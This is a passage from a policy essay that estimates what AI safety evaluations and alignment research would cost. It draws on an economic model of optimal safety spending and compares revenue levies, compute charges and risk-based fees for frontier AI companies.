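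If the definition held, the rule would also slow the race a little. A company that wanted to spend another $2 billion on making its models more capable would have to spend another $1 billion on safety.

The timing of the spending may matter as much as the share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how a planner would divide a lab's computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In this model, safety knowledge accumulates, so early research keeps reducing the danger. Shifting computing power from customers to safety early on worked almost as well as the best rule tested, which could also cut capability research. This result rests partly on the assumption that how much researchers learn depends on the share of computing power safety gets, not the amount.

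Taking computing power from customers would be expensive for a company, however. Anthropic had $16.29 billion in sales in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on computing to serve customers, so each dollar of that computing brought in almost $7. Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply. Giving an evaluator computing that costs it $1 million could therefore lose it up to $7 million in sales, so giving cash may be cheaper while chips are scarce.

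### What evaluation would cost

Evaluators' budgets and staff numbers allow a rough estimate of the cost of evaluating every frontier company. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research has six at OpenAI, so six is a reasonable size for a team. METR asked donors for about $15 million for 2026 and has fewer than 50 full-time staff, which is at least $300,000 per person. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is up to £660,000 (roughly $850,000) per technical employee, though the money also pays for grants and other staff.

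The estimates below cover the six companies that signed the White House Accord. Two teams at each company could test for dangerous skills and misbehaviour. Four teams could also attack the safeguards and check whether the company follows its own rules.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Teams per company | 2 | 4 |
| Evaluators at six companies | 72 | 144 |
| Cost per evaluator | $300,000 | $850,000 |
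| Cost of the teams | $22 million | $122 million |
| Repeating a fifth of the work as a check | $4 million | $24 million |
| **Total per year** | **$26 million** | **$147 million** |

The totals leave out model access and tokens, which the companies would have to provide anyway. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each company contribute $10 million to $50 million, which would raise $60 million to $300 million from six companies. The high estimate is well within that range. The American government spends much less. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works on testing frontier models, received $10 million for the 2026 financial year (Almeida, 2026, *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*).

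Alignment research can't be priced the way evaluations can. An evaluator can say how many people it needs to test a model for three months, but nobody knows how many researchers it would take to make a superhuman AI system reliably honest, or whether any number would be enough. A legislature can therefore estimate the cost of evaluations, but it has to decide how much alignment research it wants.

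### What the reduction in risk is worth

Jones tries to answer that question for society as a whole. His model has a typical person who divides each year's income between ordinary consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. After ten years the danger either strikes or passes, and a survivor enjoys the rest of life. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do as much good as a dollar of consumption. At that point

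s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk, and v is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1 per cent and a deliberately low guess of 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

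The full model adds diminishing returns. In its main case, the risk is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and leaves 0.5^1.58, or about a third, of the removable risk, so the total risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

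These inputs are guesses, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. For example, the risk varied from zero to 2 per cent, and the share of it that spending could remove varied from none to all. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent.

The right amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar brings about $3 of benefit in the main case, but would bring only about 30 cents if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Concern for future generations justifies spending more. Giving weight to just one future generation the size of today's population raises the main result from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

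US GDP is about $29 trillion a year. One per cent of that is $290 billion, Jones's average result is $2.3 trillion, and his main case is $4.6 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $107 billion a year at their latest quarterly rate, so they could not pay even the smallest of these sums. Jones is estimating what a society should be willing to give up, and he compares his figures with the 4 per cent of GDP that Americans lost during the pandemic, mostly through reduced economic activity. Shulman and Thornley also address governments, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports far more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without appealing to the distant future.

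The least reliable input is how much safety the money buys. Nobody has data on how much the risk from AI would fall if a year's GDP were spent on reducing it, and the model doesn't include whether there are enough researchers to fund. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

The same method can still test a smaller sum. Valuing 340 million lives at $10 million each gives $3,400 trillion. A $250 million research programme would therefore be worth its cost if it cut the chance of everyone in the United States dying by one in 14 million. Many people will find such a small reduction easy to believe, but no one could check whether a programme had achieved it, and the people running a useless programme could claim the same. The calculation is a good reason to spend more than the world does now, but it gives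 little help in choosing between $250 million and $2.5 billion.

### What a levy on revenue would raise

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Donors have promised METR $71 million, which is about 0.7 per cent of that quarter's revenue, or about 0.18 per cent of a full year's revenue at the same rate.

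A levy of 0.5 per cent on annual revenue of $50 billion would raise $250 million. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so it is higher than a fast-growing company's actual revenue over the past year. Such a company would owe much more if the levy were based on annualised revenue.

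| Company and measure | Revenue | Levy at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, third quarter times four | $40 billion | $200 million |
| OpenAI, annualised at the end of September | About $50 billion | $250 million |
| OpenAI, higher annualised figure in another report | $70 billion | $350 million |
| Anthropic, 12 months to September | $35 billion | $175 million |
| Anthropic, third quarter times four | $67 billion | $336 million |

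The Anthropic figures come from thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus. Gulf News warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently, so a levy would need a common rule for counting it. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider that keeps $20, one developer might record $100 of revenue and another $80.

The levy wouldn't strain either company. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, and a 0.5 per cent levy would have added $50 million to it. Anthropic's operating loss was only $567 million, so an $84 million levy would have been more noticeable, but the company had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A levy on profits would have raised nothing from either company in the third quarter.

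Anthropic has already promised to give away far more than this. In October it committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund for the public good, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. Anthropic was then seeking a valuation of nearly $1.4 trillion, at which those shares would be worth about $70 billion, enough to pay its levy at the third-quarter rate for two centuries. But Anthropic will own the fund outright and has not reserved any of it for safety. The fund may give to nonprofits of any kind, make payments to particular groups of people, or help workers who lose their jobs to AI. The promise shows that Anthropic can afford a levy, but it doesn't replace one.

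### Could the field spend the money well?

A 0.5 per cent levy would cost OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $536 million a year at their third-quarter rates. There are probably too few specialists to spend that much on. Evaluations would require 144 evaluators under the high estimate, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole specialist workforce is only a few hundred people.

More money would bring in some more people. In an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes said that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising quickly. By June 2026, METR had recruited researchers from leading doctoral programmes and given some of its best contractors full-time jobs. It credited both its donors' generosity and candidates' interest.

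Companies can raise their offers too. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September and annual revenue of $6.6 million per employee. If a levy gave 300 evaluators a pay rise of $200,000 each, and the labs raised their own pay to match, the levy would cost $60 million without adding any evaluators. More evaluators might have left without the rise, however. Training new people avoids this problem but takes longer.

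Organisations also need time to turn a grant into results. In October 2024 METR announced about $17 million in funding from The Audacious Project, its part of a $38 million award shared with the research institute RAND (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). METR's first Frontier Risk Report came out 19 months later. Donors are already funding rapid growth at other groups. Coefficient Giving's latest large grant to Epoch AI was $22.7 million in October 2026, up from $8.5 million in April 2025.

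The Alignment Project's first round gives some idea of how much good research lacks funding. The programme shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60 from £27 million, an average of at most £450,000 each. Funding the other 41 at that average would have cost about £18 million, or roughly $24 million. A larger and better-known fund would attract more proposals, including expensive ones that need a lot of computing, but this backlog would cost far less than $500 million to fund.

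If a fund had $250 million to spend by December and only $100 million of good proposals, it would have to spend the rest on work it would otherwise reject. Weak research wastes money and its supervisors' time. A weak evaluation can do more harm, because it may lead a company or a regulator to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

The high estimate for evaluations and the Alignment Project's backlog together come to about $171 million, or 0.16 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A levy could sensibly start at about 0.2 per cent and rise towards 0.5 per cent as the field grew, and the fund could save whatever it couldn't spend well. The rate could be lower if Google, Meta and others also paid. Starting low means spending less in the early years, when safety research may do the most good, so the fund should spend first on training and computing, which can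 expand faster than the supply of experienced researchers.

A fixed percentage of revenue would not produce a steady income. *An update on AI's most important number*, by You and Bye, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. A 0.5 per cent levy would have risen from $65 million to more than $200 million. Saving some of the money when revenue is high would keep evaluators employed if revenue fell.

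### Revenue, computing power or risk?

Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the proceeds on safety research. For three invented companies, the table compares a charge on computing, a charge on revenue and a fixed fee for assessing each developer.

| | Revenue | Spending on computing | 0.5% of revenue | 2% of computing | Fixed assessment fee |
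|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | $50 billion | $12 billion | $250 million | $240 million | $3 million |
| New lab with no product yet | None | $1 billion | Nothing | $20 million | $3 million |
| Small specialist | $100 million | $10 million | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | $3 million |

The fixed fee is the worst of these for competition. It takes 3 per cent of the small specialist's revenue and almost none of the large lab's, so it would help the biggest companies keep newcomers out. A levy on revenue is easy to audit and grows with a company's ability to pay. Most small developers could be exempt. If the levy applied only to revenue above $500 million, the threshold in the Illinois law, a company with revenue of $501 million would owe $5,000. If it applied to all the revenue of any company over the threshold, the same company would owe $2.5 million and have a good reason to keep its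 revenue just below the threshold.

However, if contributions are based on AI revenue, some important companies could pay little or nothing. The new lab in the table could be training a dangerous model with investors' money and would pay nothing until it had customers. Google and Meta can put AI into products funded by advertising, so they might report little AI revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides AI, would pay in full.

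A charge on computing would reach all frontier AI companies, but the amount of computing used to train a model is an unreliable guide to how dangerous it is. Hooker (2024) argues that governments' current rules, which treat a model as risky once its training passes a certain amount of computing, are short-sighted. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that different kinds of training improve a model by different amounts for the same computing. Training a model to reason, which comes after the main training run, probably improves it more for each additional unit of computing. A developer could therefore reduce its charge by using less computing to reach the same dangerous abilities.

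The charge would also apply to computing that a company uses for safety research and for monitoring its own agents. Exempting that work would bring back the problem of labels, and Anthropic runs its computing as a single pool, so an inspector would struggle to separate one use from another. I would charge each large company a percentage of its revenue or a percentage of all its computing, whichever is higher, and set the computing percentage lower than the one in the table. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would then usually pay on revenue, and the computing charge would cover large labs without customers and companies that give their AI away.

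Charging by assessed risk is the only one of these methods that directly rewards care, but it would make the assessor's opinion worth a great deal of money. Suppose a company with $50 billion of revenue pays 0.2 per cent if its safeguards are strong and 0.8 per cent if they are weak. The difference is $300 million a year, twice the high estimate of the cost of evaluating the whole industry. The company could afford to spend heavily on lawyers and experts to dispute a bad grade, while a small developer with an equally good case could not. A 10 per cent discount on a $250 million bill would be worth only $25 million, which would give the company less reason to dispute its grade but also less reason to be careful.
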